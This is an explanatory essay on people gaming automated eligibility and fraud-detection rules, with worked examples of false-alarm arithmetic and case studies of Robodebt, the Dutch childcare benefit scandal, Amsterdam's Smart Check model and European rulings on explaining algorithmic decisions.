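Someone with a good job and a clean record has more to lose from a fraud finding than someone with neither. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti found that an agency that checks everyone at the same rate should usually stop raising that rate before it deters the people with the least to lose, because deterring them costs too much. Some remaining gaming therefore doesn't mean the checks have failed.

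### Rare checks or heavy penalties

Applicants in this model respond only to *pΔ*, the chance of getting caught multiplied by the loss. To deter them from inventing assets, *pΔ* has to be at least 0.4, the difference between the credential's cost and the gaming cost. Catching one faker in five and taking 2 from each deters them as well as catching one in a hundred and taking 40 from each.

These policies affect honest people very differently because checks make mistakes. Suppose an audit flags an honest applicant a quarter as often as it catches a faker, and that the harm of a false accusation is half the square of the penalty, as in Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's illustration.

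| Loss when caught | Fakers caught | Honest people flagged, per 10,000 | Harm to each | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 500 | 2 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 10% | 250 | 8 | 2,000 |
| 8 | 5% | 125 | 32 | 4,000 |
| 40 | 1% | 25 | 800 | 20,000 |

An agency that does not bear the harm to people it falsely accuses considers only the expense of checks and the number of good applicants it turns away by mistake. Both fall as it checks less, so it prefers the bottom row, or the heaviest penalty the law allows. A social planner, who counts that harm too, checks more often and punishes less.

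The planner doesn't choose the lightest possible penalty either, because checks cost money and each one can flag an honest person. One part of the total cost is proportional to 1/*Δ* and another is proportional to *Δ*, and the best penalty balances the two. This balance doesn't depend on how tempting it is to fake, so if faking becomes more tempting, the planner should check more often and keep the penalty the same.

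Too much checking can also deter qualified people. Once nobody is faking, further checks can only flag honest people. If an accusation brings a loss of 8 and checks catch half of all fakers, an honest applicant can expect to lose 0.25 × 0.5 × 8 = 1 from false accusations. Acceptance is also worth 1, so qualified people have no reason to apply.

The conclusion about penalties depends on the assumption that harm rises faster than the penalty. If harm rose in proportion to the penalty, every row of the table would have the same total. The assumption is reasonable for people with little money, who can usually absorb a $200 loss but may lose their home after a $20,000 one.

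### Three in four flagged people are innocent

Suppose an agency checks 100,000 claimants, 2 per cent of whom have misreported. The check flags 80 per cent of those who misreported, but also 5 per cent of those who reported correctly.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Honest | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,500 | 93,500 | 100,000 |

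Of the 6,500 people flagged, 4,900 are innocent, or about three in four. The check clears 95 per cent of honest claimants, but they outnumber the people who misreported by 49 to 1. Most of the flagged people would be guilty only if the check flagged fewer than about 1.6 per cent of honest claimants.

A flagged person is still about 12 times as likely to have misreported as the average claimant, so a flag justifies examining the file, but not sending a bill. If an officer then examines the 6,500 files with a second check that has the same error rates but makes independent mistakes, 1,280 guilty people and 245 innocent ones remain flagged, so about five in six are guilty. A second check that relies on the same faulty record would remove hardly any of the mistakes.

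False alarms also weaken deterrence if the agency treats a flag as proof. In this example, lying raises a claimant's chance of punishment from 5 to 80 per cent, so claimants still have a strong reason to be honest. A check that flagged honest and dishonest people equally often would deter nobody, because lying would be no riskier than telling the truth.

### How Robodebt made debts out of averages

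Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. The Department of Human Services, which paid social security benefits through its agency Centrelink, wanted to recover money from people who had under-reported their wages. (All dollar amounts in the Robodebt account are Australian.)

The department had compared people's reported earnings with tax records for years. It used to review about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Under Robodebt the department planned to act on 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, roughly 14 times as many a year, with as little human work as possible. According to the overview of a 2023 royal commission, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the earlier reviews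 had probably already recovered most of the money. The remaining files therefore probably contained a smaller share of real overpayments, which makes false alarms more common among the people flagged.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how Robodebt worked. The system took a person's annual earnings from the tax office and divided them evenly among the 26 fortnights of the year. It compared this average with the earnings the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to disprove it and demanded repayment from anyone who couldn't.

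Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, then leaves her job and receives a student benefit for the second half. She correctly reports no earnings while she studies. The system spreads her annual earnings of $26,000 evenly across the year, assigning $1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar above $400, the system calculates that she was overpaid by $300 a fortnight, or $3,900 in total. With the scheme's 10 per cent penalty, she is billed $4,290 even though she owes nothing.

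Deanna Amato, who brought the test case that ended the scheme, had a similar history. She worked full-time for six months and then studied.

Averaging is also a poor way to find people who did misreport. Someone who hid a single $2,000 pay packet and earned nothing else that year would average $77 a fortnight, too little to affect the benefit in this example. Cash wages that employers hid from the tax office would leave no record. A woman who earned a steady $1,000 a fortnight while reporting zero would have the same annual total as the honest student, so the tax record could not distinguish them.

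The method could only work for people with steady earnings, and very few recipients had them. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford analysed official data for the royal commission and summarised the results on the tax policy blog Austaxpolicy. Among recipients with any earnings, income was stable over the year for fewer than 3 per cent of those on youth payments, around 5 per cent of those on the main unemployment and student benefits, and between 5 and 10 per cent of parents. More than 80 per cent of those whose income varied had periods when it differed from their average by over $200 a fortnight. Since 1980, governments had amended the law more than 20 times to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual work, the kind of work that averaging misrepresents.

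### Proving a payslip from five years ago

Robodebt shifted the burden of proof from the department to recipients, who had to show that they didn't owe a debt, often by documenting wages they had earned up to five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some recipients couldn't get replacements because their employers had closed, and others didn't want a former boss to learn that they had been on benefits.

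Many people never knew that the department had contacted them, because it wrote to old addresses and to online accounts they no longer checked. It left the compliance section's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent made contact. Some people logged in and confirmed that their annual income total was correct, without being warned that the system would then spread it across the year.

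In the example of 100,000 claimants, suppose 60 per cent of the 4,900 innocent people who were flagged failed to respond. The agency would charge 2,940 innocent people, more than the 2,000 who had misreported. Robodebt did worse, because averaging flagged honest people with irregular earnings far more often than 5 per cent of the time. By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those in the online scheme. Extracts from the royal commission's report in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* show that the pilot had already indicated that, at full scale, about 60 per cent of the planned reviews could be expected to produce debts that were probably inaccurate.

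The department collected the debts by cutting people's current benefits, taking their tax refunds and ordering banks to hand over savings. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) describes a Melbourne mother who lost $11,500 from her bank account overnight in 2017, although she had agreed to a payment plan. She could not afford medical care for her sick daughter.

Robodebt could not have deterred much misreporting. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model assumes that people know the checking policy before they act, but the scheme covered benefits paid as far back as the financial year 2010–11, when nobody could have expected it. Reporting honestly did little to protect people who learned about the scheme while on benefits, because a truthful report of irregular earnings could lead to the same bill as a false one.

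The scheme also differs from the rare checks and harsh penalties that the model predicts for a body that ignores the harm of false accusations. In the model, a wrongly flagged person counts as a mistake, but the department counted a wrongly raised debt as money saved. Senior staff judged the scheme by the number of reviews completed and the savings achieved, and automation passed most of the checking to recipients. The department therefore had reason to check as many people as possible and little reason to make the checks accurate.

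### What the royal commission found

The department had received a warning before the scheme began. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that the law required officials to use people's actual fortnightly income. A briefing for ministers in February 2015 therefore said that the law would have to change. Weeks later, the proposal to Cabinet left out averaging and stated that officials would not change how they assessed income. The government expected the package containing the scheme to save $1.7 billion over five years.

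By January 2017 newspapers were reporting many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, had begun an inquiry. Officials gave the Ombudsman a misleading account of the 2014 advice, and in April the Ombudsman concluded in a report that the system complied with the law. Ministers cited the report against critics for the next two years.

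Members of the appeals tribunal kept rejecting debts based only on averages. The department corrected those cases, did not appeal, and continued the scheme. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not learn from them. In August 2018 a private law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, but the government never had the draft completed. The scheme ended only after the Solicitor-General, the government's second-ranking law officer, gave similar advice in September 2019 and Amato's case was about to succeed.

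The royal commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It also found that several people accused of owing money under the scheme had died by suicide, and that neither department had reviewed the scheme as a whole in response.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It said agencies that automate decisions should explain the process in plain language and give people a clear way to seek review. It also said the government should consider creating a body to audit automated systems for fairness and accuracy, and should restore a six-year limit on recovering old benefit debts. Finally, the commission recommended that staff not collect a debt while the person is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows it. Pausing collection would have helped more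 people than a better formula, because people who owe nothing can often correct a mistake before they lose money if they have time and a working phone number to call.

In 2026 the government published a sealed chapter containing referrals of several people for investigation, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two former senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal, and the other had misled the Ombudsman. The commission cleared four other people, including Scott Morrison, who had taken the proposal to Cabinet as social services minister and later became prime minister. It did not refer the two officials to prosecutors, because their key admissions could not be used as evidence in a criminal trial.

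### The bill for Robodebt

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judge Beach (2026) put the unlawful debts at no less than $1.763 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of almost $2,000 each. In 2020 it announced that it would refund the money and cancel the unpaid debts.

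Refunds did not compensate people for distress or for the effects of going without the money. A class action led to a settlement of about $112 million in 2021. The royal commission then uncovered thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen. These supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. In June 2026 Beach set aside the orders approving the earlier settlement and approved a new settlement, under which the government pays up to $548.5 million more. Of this, $475 million is compensation, and the rest covers legal and administrative costs.

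People who repaid some or all of an unlawful debt can claim a fixed $1,750 without providing evidence, unless a proper recalculation showed that they owed at least as much as the government had collected. People excluded by that recalculation, and people who never paid anything, can get $1,000 if they show that they suffered a loss. Anyone in these groups can ask for an individual assessment instead, which can include up to $50,000 for a psychiatric illness. People who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died can also claim if a Robodebt contributed materially to the death.

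About 125,000 people have registered for the settlement, according to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. After $35 million goes to the company that funded part of the litigation, the compensation comes to about $3,500 each. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists fixed payments for October 2026 to March 2027 and individual payments from mid-2028. The government will not deduct other debts from the money. In *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*, the Department of Social Services promises a law to exempt the payments from income tax.

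### How much of Robodebt was gaming

The royal commission heard that fraud in the welfare system was "miniscule", a finding that also appears in the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Nobody has an exact fraud figure for Robodebt, because the scheme never investigated whether individuals had lied.

Centrelink had overpaid some people. The settlement has one category for people whose recalculated debt was at least as large as the amount collected. It gives no compensation to another category, people whose debts the department based on earnings they had supplied themselves. But an overpayment isn't proof of gaming. Centrelink counted income by its own fortnights, which often didn't match an employer's pay periods, and casual workers could easily report a shift in the wrong fortnight. The department still added a penalty that the law allowed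 only if a person had failed to report a change in income.

The number of innocent people is easier to establish than the number who lied. The government dropped debts it had calculated from averaged income for hundreds of thousands of people. Even if some of them had under-reported their earnings on purpose, the department had no evidence of which ones.

### Childcare benefit in the Netherlands

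The Dutch scandal began with actual gaming. The Tax Administration pays childcare benefit to working parents in advance and calculates their entitlement after the end of the year. Parents have to pay part of the cost themselves. Some childminding agencies offered parents free care and made up for the missing contribution by claiming for extra hours or a higher price. These agencies falsified inputs as intermediaries, and some of their customers probably did not know that anything was wrong.

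In 2013 television journalists reported that a gang had brought people from Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses, claim rent and health benefits, and leave. The fraud amounted to a few million euros, but members of parliament demanded tougher checks. The Tax Administration set up an anti-fraud team, and officials expected the recovered benefits to cover the cost of the extra checks.

The Tax Administration also began to use a *risk model* for childcare benefit, which scored applications by how likely they were to be incorrect. The model learned from earlier applications that staff had marked as correct or incorrect, and staff examined the highest-scoring new ones by hand. Its inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and a low income could also raise the score. According to Amnesty International, these staff could not see why an application had scored highly.

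An official cannot tell from a parent's nationality whether a child went to a childminder. The Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled in 2020 that using nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the Tax Administration €2.75 million. The training data had another weakness that removing nationality would not fix. An application can be incorrect because a parent forgot a signature, misjudged next year's income or misunderstood a form. A model trained on such cases learns to identify people who make mistakes, and parents who read Dutch poorly or have irregular work are likely to make more of them.

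### Losing everything over a small fault

Most of the damage occurred after families had been selected for checks. Suppose a family's childcare costs €10,000 a year, the benefit pays €9,000, and the parents can prove they paid €800 of their €1,000 share. If officials had based the benefit on the €9,800 of proven costs, the family would have been entitled to 90 per cent of that, or €8,820, and would have owed €180. The Tax Administration instead held that the family was entitled to nothing and reclaimed the full €9,000, 50 times as much.

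Officials believed the law left them no choice. The Council of State, the country's highest court for such disputes, upheld this reading for years before abandoning it in October 2019. Parents whom the Tax Administration labelled as having acted with intent or gross negligence could not get an ordinary payment plan, so a family might have to repay several years of benefit at once. Many lost savings, homes or jobs.

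The anti-fraud team also investigated whole agencies at a time. In 2014 it stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used a childminding agency in Eindhoven that it suspected. The National Ombudsman criticised this in 2017 because officials had not first established what each family had done.

The severe penalty did little to encourage honesty. A parent who was €200 short lost as much as one who had invented a child's entire year of care, so parents who knew they had missed a payment had nothing more to lose by falsifying the rest. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's terms, the loss when caught was huge, but it fell mostly on people who had not chosen to fake anything, and the threat of a penalty could not deter their mistakes.

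The risk model and the recovery rule caused separate harms. The model selected families for officials to examine, and it was more likely to select foreign parents. Choosing families by lottery would have ended that discrimination, but a chosen family could still have lost a year's benefit over €200. The Eindhoven families came under suspicion through their agency, so a perfectly fair model would not have protected them. If officials had recovered only the amount in doubt, the model's errors would have left most families with an afternoon of paperwork and a small bill.

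In December 2020 a parliamentary committee reported that the treatment of parents had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it also blamed ministers, members of parliament and judges. The government, which had already promised €30,000 to each wronged parent, resigned in January 2021. By 2025 about 69,000 parents had applied, and officials had recognised around 40,000 of them as victims.

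Gaming made up a small share of cases here too, though again nobody measured it properly. Some agencies committed fraud, and some parents knowingly took part. But officials who later reviewed the cases labelled as intent or gross negligence found the label unjustified in the great majority of them. One also cannot infer how many parents cheated from the number of recognised victims, because a parent could have made a false claim and still have suffered an unlawful recovery.

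### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

A court in The Hague had meanwhile stopped a separate government system that secretly scored people's risk of fraud. Amsterdam officials thought they could do better and developed Smart Check, a model to flag applications for the city's welfare benefit for a closer look. They later gave journalists from Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* access to the model and its results, which is why so much is known about it.

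The developers trained Smart Check on about 3,400 earlier investigations. It used 15 inputs, such as a person's assets, earlier benefit claims and the number of addresses on file. They left out nationality, gender and age, and chose a model whose scores they could explain input by input. A flag led a caseworker to investigate but did not stop anyone's benefit. This avoided the worst feature of both scandals, though an investigation still involves questions about bank accounts and home life.

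Although the first version left out nationality, it wrongly flagged people with a migrant background more often than others. Other inputs can carry much of the same information, and the earlier investigations may have focused on some groups more than others. The developers responded by reweighting the training data, giving less weight to past cases in which people with a non-Western nationality had made significant errors and more weight to such cases among Western nationals. The groups then had similar rates of wrong flags on the test data.

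A council representing welfare recipients still opposed the project. Its members objected to treating applicants as suspects and doubted that the benefits justified the risk.

In 2023 the city tried Smart Check on almost 1,600 new applications over about three months. The bias returned in the opposite direction, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. A likely reason is that the new applicants differed from the people in the old investigations, so weights that corrected the bias in the old records did not correct it in the new ones. Electricity companies have the same problem when they inspect mainly one small city.

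The model also flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding incorrect applications. The pilot was too small to measure small differences between groups reliably. But officials had hoped the model would reduce investigations of innocent people, so even without the bias they had little reason to continue testing it.

The alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the project in November 2023, after the city had spent about half a million euros on it. Caseworkers went back to deciding for themselves whom to investigate. Their earlier decisions had supplied the training data and were probably one source of the bias in the first model.

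## Should the rule be secret?

Amsterdam let journalists inspect Smart Check, but many agencies and lenders keep their rules secret, and they often give gaming as the reason. Their argument has three premises:

- People can game a rule only if they know it.
- Gaming makes the rule's decisions less accurate.
- The lost accuracy matters more than an applicant's claim to know why the answer was no.

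### Who learns a secret rule

Some people usually know a secret rule or can work it out. Colombian municipal officials received the Sisbén formula, and a fraudster in Kenya worked out a lender's formula with 30 SIM cards. In an example from Bambauer and Zarsky, American police guidelines for spotting drug couriers on motorways told officers to look for a key ring with a single key, fast-food bags and an air freshener. A large drug ring can infer these signs from its own drivers' encounters with the police, and then send drivers out in clean cars with more keys. An innocent driver has less information and little reason to look for it. Innocent people and small-time smugglers therefore make up a larger share of the drivers police stop.

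Bambauer and Zarsky expect richer and better-educated people to have the advantage in most settings, because gaming takes information, time and money. They add that changing a rule often reduces gaming overall but rewards the most determined gamers, who keep working out each new version.

Groups of ordinary people can also try to uncover a rule. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) mentions a campaign in Germany that collected people's data to reverse-engineer the credit bureau SCHUFA's secret formula.

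Knowing a rule isn't always enough to game it. Cofone and Strandburg imagine an employer who prefers tall people for restocking shelves. A five-foot-one applicant who learns this can't become taller, but can point out that short people reach the lower shelves more easily. Cofone and Strandburg also argue that a form's questions reveal much of the rule, and that complex models are hard to game because people would have to change many inputs together. This last point was stronger in 2019, before applicants could ask a language model which changes to make.

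### What people do when they have to guess

Applicants who don't know a rule act on what they think it is. In the earlier threshold example, people qualify at 50 and will raise their scores by up to 20 points to get in. Suppose the agency hides the threshold and all applicants make the same guess about it.

| Threshold that people believe in | Mistakes per 100 applicants if it is really 50 | Mistakes per 100 applicants if it is really 70 |
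|---|---|---|
| 45 | none | 20 qualified people refused |
| 50 | 20 unqualified people accepted | 20 qualified people refused |
| 60 | 10 unqualified people accepted | 20 qualified people refused |
| 70 | none | none |
| 80 | none | 10 qualified people refused |

Hiding the threshold can only make an agency's decisions less accurate if the agency has already raised it to 70 to counter gaming. If everyone guessed that the threshold was 69, people who started between 49 and 69 would score 69 or less, and the agency would refuse them.

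Hiding the threshold can only improve accuracy for an agency that ignores gaming and sets it at 50. If people believe the threshold is 45, the agency makes no mistakes and no qualified person has to do anything to be accepted, which is better than any public threshold. But the agency doesn't control what people believe. If successful applicants tell their neighbours what they scored, beliefs will move towards 50 and the mistakes will return.

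Ghalme and colleagues define the *price of opacity* as a rule's error when it is hidden minus its error when it is public, so the price is negative when hiding the rule makes it more accurate. They proved that in their model, secrecy can turn acceptances into refusals but never the reverse, because people who know the rule get in whenever doing so is worth it to them. Some of the people who lose out are unqualified, so refusing them is correct. The public rule accepted them by mistake, so there can't be more of them than the public rule's total mistakes. If the share of applicants who lose out is more than twice the public rule's error rate, most of them must be qualified, and the price of opacity is positive.

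The threshold of 70 meets this condition because it makes no mistakes when it is public. The threshold of 50 misclassifies 20 per cent of applicants, so more than 40 per cent would have to lose out to meet the condition, but at most 20 per cent can. Secrecy always does harm when the condition is met, and it can do harm even when the condition is not met.

Ghalme and colleagues also simulated gaming with 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, an American lending platform. They used Hardt and colleagues' algorithm, which accounts for gaming, and let each simulated borrower guess the rule from a sample of other borrowers' results. With small samples, hiding the rule raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points, and roughly half of the qualified borrowers were denied a loan they would have got under a public rule. Even when each borrower saw 4,096 results, hiding the rule still raised the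 error rate by about 4 points. They counted a borrower as qualified if Prosper's risk score was good, so the study doesn't measure how well either rule predicts repayment.

Prosper's records also include users' social connections, so Ghalme and colleagues could simulate people who learn about the rule only from their friends and friends of friends. One user, most of whose contacts had been refused, changed her details and was refused, though she would have got the loan with her true ones. Another could have qualified with reasonable effort but wrongly concluded that it would take too much. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes related research in which groups learn a rule only from people like themselves, and some groups get unfair decisions because they see fewer useful examples.

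The Prosper simulation assumes that the lender has already allowed for gaming. In the Kenyan experiment, publishing a rule that made no such allowance raised its error by about 23 per cent. The claim that gaming harms accuracy is therefore strongest for rules whose designers ignored it.

### When people know only last year's rule

Some institutions publish a rule after they have used it. Universities, for example, often publish past cut-off scores. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) compares a decision-maker who announces each new rule with one whose applicants know only the previous rules. These applicants respond to an average of the past rules, in which each rule counts *γ* times as much as the one after it, so a *γ* near 1 means a long memory.

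Suppose an employer has hired people with a typing certificate for many years, then switches to a spreadsheet certificate without saying so. Applicants have time to earn only one. If *γ* is 0.9, they keep choosing the typing certificate for seven hiring rounds, until the rounds under the new rule outweigh those under the old one. If *γ* is 0.99, this takes 69 rounds. Announcing the switch would have prevented these mistakes.

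Shao and colleagues proved that the number of extra mistakes can grow in proportion to 1/(1 − *γ*), which is 10 in the first case and 100 in the second. Hiding the current rule also makes it harder to learn from refusals. People who can't meet a public rule have no reason to change their inputs, so the decision-maker sees their true ones. If the rule is hidden, they may have changed their inputs and still been refused. In the worst case, this multiplies the number of mistakes by the number of different true inputs that can be changed into the same final inputs.

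These results describe the worst possible sequence of applicants. They also assume that some rule would sort everyone perfectly once people respond to it, that the decision-maker learns after each decision who really qualified, and that its learning method uses no randomness. If the decision-maker keeps one rule for many years, the extra mistakes eventually stop, because last year's rule is still in force. The results are therefore mainly a warning against combining secrecy with frequent changes.

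### The claim to an explanation

Secret rules harm honest applicants in other ways besides making decisions less accurate. Applicants who don't know which records count can't tell when a wrong entry caused a refusal. They also have less reason to pay on time if they don't know that late payments lower their credit scores. Cofone and Strandburg describe disclosing such factors as a lesson in good financial habits, which also benefits the lender if people follow it.

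Cofone and Strandburg also warn that decision-makers have reasons to exaggerate the threat of gaming. Secrecy can hide bias, shortcuts or a weak proxy, and a weak proxy is easy to game and embarrassing to publish. When Colombia's planning department refused to explain Sisbén IV, it cited economic stability. It would have been more convincing if it had named the inputs people could change and estimated how many families would change them.

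Bambauer and Zarsky take the danger of gaming more seriously, and they point out that laws requiring openness often make gaming easier. But they don't conclude that rules should be secret. They decline to rank four values that can conflict: accuracy, people's control over how others judge them, a fair distribution of errors, and avoiding wasted effort. They also note that American police have to document their grounds for every arrest and for most stops and searches, even though criminals can learn from those explanations. Here the law puts a suspect's claim to an explanation above the accuracy that secrecy might protect.

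The case for secrecy is stronger for a rule that decides whom to inspect than for one that decides who qualifies. A family needs to know that a benefit depends on income, but it doesn't need to know which pattern of bank transfers triggers an inspection. An honest family still has reason to care about the inspection rule, because inspections are intrusive and may fall unfairly on some groups.

### Publishing part of the rule

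An agency can always publish what its rule predicts, because applicants can't alter that choice. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of a parole system that predicts whether a prisoner will be arrested again, although the authorities want to know whether the prisoner will commit a violent crime. Publishing what the system predicts lets people object to the mismatch without helping prisoners game the score.

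Publishing the inputs but not their weights is a common compromise. It works well when the inputs are hard to change. Cofone and Strandburg report that Canadian banks publish how they assess mortgage risk and see no gaming, because the inputs are facts such as income and employment. The compromise offers less protection when the input is something like refrigerator ownership, since any family can guess whether owning one helps or hurts its claim. Indonesian households denied owning televisions without seeing the formula. Hiding the weights mainly prevents people from working out which lie would be enough to qualify.

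Yoo (2024), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI*, argues that publishing a model's inputs and their weights is not enough without information about its training data. The 15 inputs to Amsterdam's model did not include nationality, and nobody could have found the model's bias from that list alone.

An agency can instead explain each decision to the person it affects. The safest version shows people their own recorded inputs. Cofone and Strandburg consider this unlikely to encourage gaming, and it would have let Colombian families see that a clerk had altered their answers. A more useful version also tells people what change would have led to a different decision. This encourages improvement when a borrower learns that two late payments caused the refusal, but it shows the family with 35 points that it could have qualified by hiding its refrigerator.

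Outside auditors can examine the whole rule without publishing it. In testimony on openparliament.ca, a witness told Canadian members of parliament that published tests of an algorithm could provide a check on it without making it easier to circumvent. Auditors can find out whether a rule discriminates or makes too many mistakes, but they can't correct errors in one family's file. Shao and colleagues list another compromise that researchers have studied, in which the decision-maker publishes several possible rules without revealing which one it uses.

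Randomness can make even a public rule hard to game. In the threshold example, suppose the agency refuses everyone below 40, accepts everyone from 60 up, and holds a lottery for those in between. The chance of winning rises by 5 percentage points with each point of score, so it is 50 per cent for someone who scores 50. Raising a score by a point costs 0.05 and brings an expected gain of 0.05, so gaming brings no profit. On average, the agency accepts 2.5 unqualified people and refuses 2.5 qualified people in every 100 applicants. A public threshold of 60 would lead to twice as many mistakes.

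The drawback is that a qualified person who scores 55 loses the lottery a quarter of the time, and an unqualified person who scores 45 wins it a quarter of the time. The agency would also have to stop people from reapplying until they won. And if gaming is half as hard as the agency believes, everyone who would otherwise score between 20 and 60 will raise their score to 60 and get in.

### What European courts have required

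The argument for secrecy is strongest in fraud detection, and the Dutch system SyRI (System Risk Indication) tested it there. SyRI combined data from separate government databases to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Its legislation passed in 2014, after nearly a decade of pilot projects with no specific legal basis, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states*. The government kept the risk model secret, arguing that people could otherwise adapt their behaviour to it.

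In February 2020 The Hague District Court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). The judges accepted that the state had good reason to fight fraud, but they could not check how the model worked, and the government had no duty to tell people that it had flagged them. Liberties' *Dutch Court Rules Welfare Surveillance System Violates ECHR* also mentions the risk of stigmatising the poor neighbourhoods where the government used SyRI. The court objected that the law offered neither insight into the model nor enough other safeguards to make up for the secrecy, but it did not order the government to publish the model.

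Credit scoring raised the question of who must explain an automated decision. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people and entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". After a bank refused her a loan, a woman in Germany asked the credit agency SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

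In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. Otherwise neither the bank nor SCHUFA would have owed the woman an explanation, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score. The ruling made credit bureaus responsible for explaining their scores but left open how much they had to explain.

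The CJEU answered that question in February 2025 in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, even though her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain, clearly and concisely, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. Providing a complex formula would not be enough, according to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*. The court suggested that a company could tell people how far a change in their data would have altered the result.

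That kind of explanation is the most useful to both honest applicants and gamers. It is less risky for credit files, which lenders fill in, than it would be for a household interview. The case concerned trade secrets, and the court did not have to weigh the danger of gaming. Companies can still object to disclosing a trade secret, but they must show it to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation, according to Stibbe's *CJEU confirms “right of explanation”*. The GDPR also lets governments limit people's right of access by law for purposes such as taxation and social security, so a benefits office may owe less of an explanation than a credit bureau.

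### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems that public bodies use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits, and systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The credit category excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

Developers of high-risk systems must check the quality of their training data, test the system's accuracy, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. They must also register most such systems in an EU database, with a short description of the inputs and how the system works. This resembles publishing the inputs without the weights. Public bodies and lenders that use these systems must assess the effects on fundamental rights and tell applicants that AI is involved. Someone seriously harmed by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main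 elements of the decision.

The main duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those that assess credit, according to the National Law Review. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives standards bodies time to specify how developers can comply. As of December 2026, applicants in the EU therefore still rely mainly on the GDPR for an explanation.

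The Act also doesn't cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so a harmful rule as simple as Robodebt's averaging formula would probably fall outside it.
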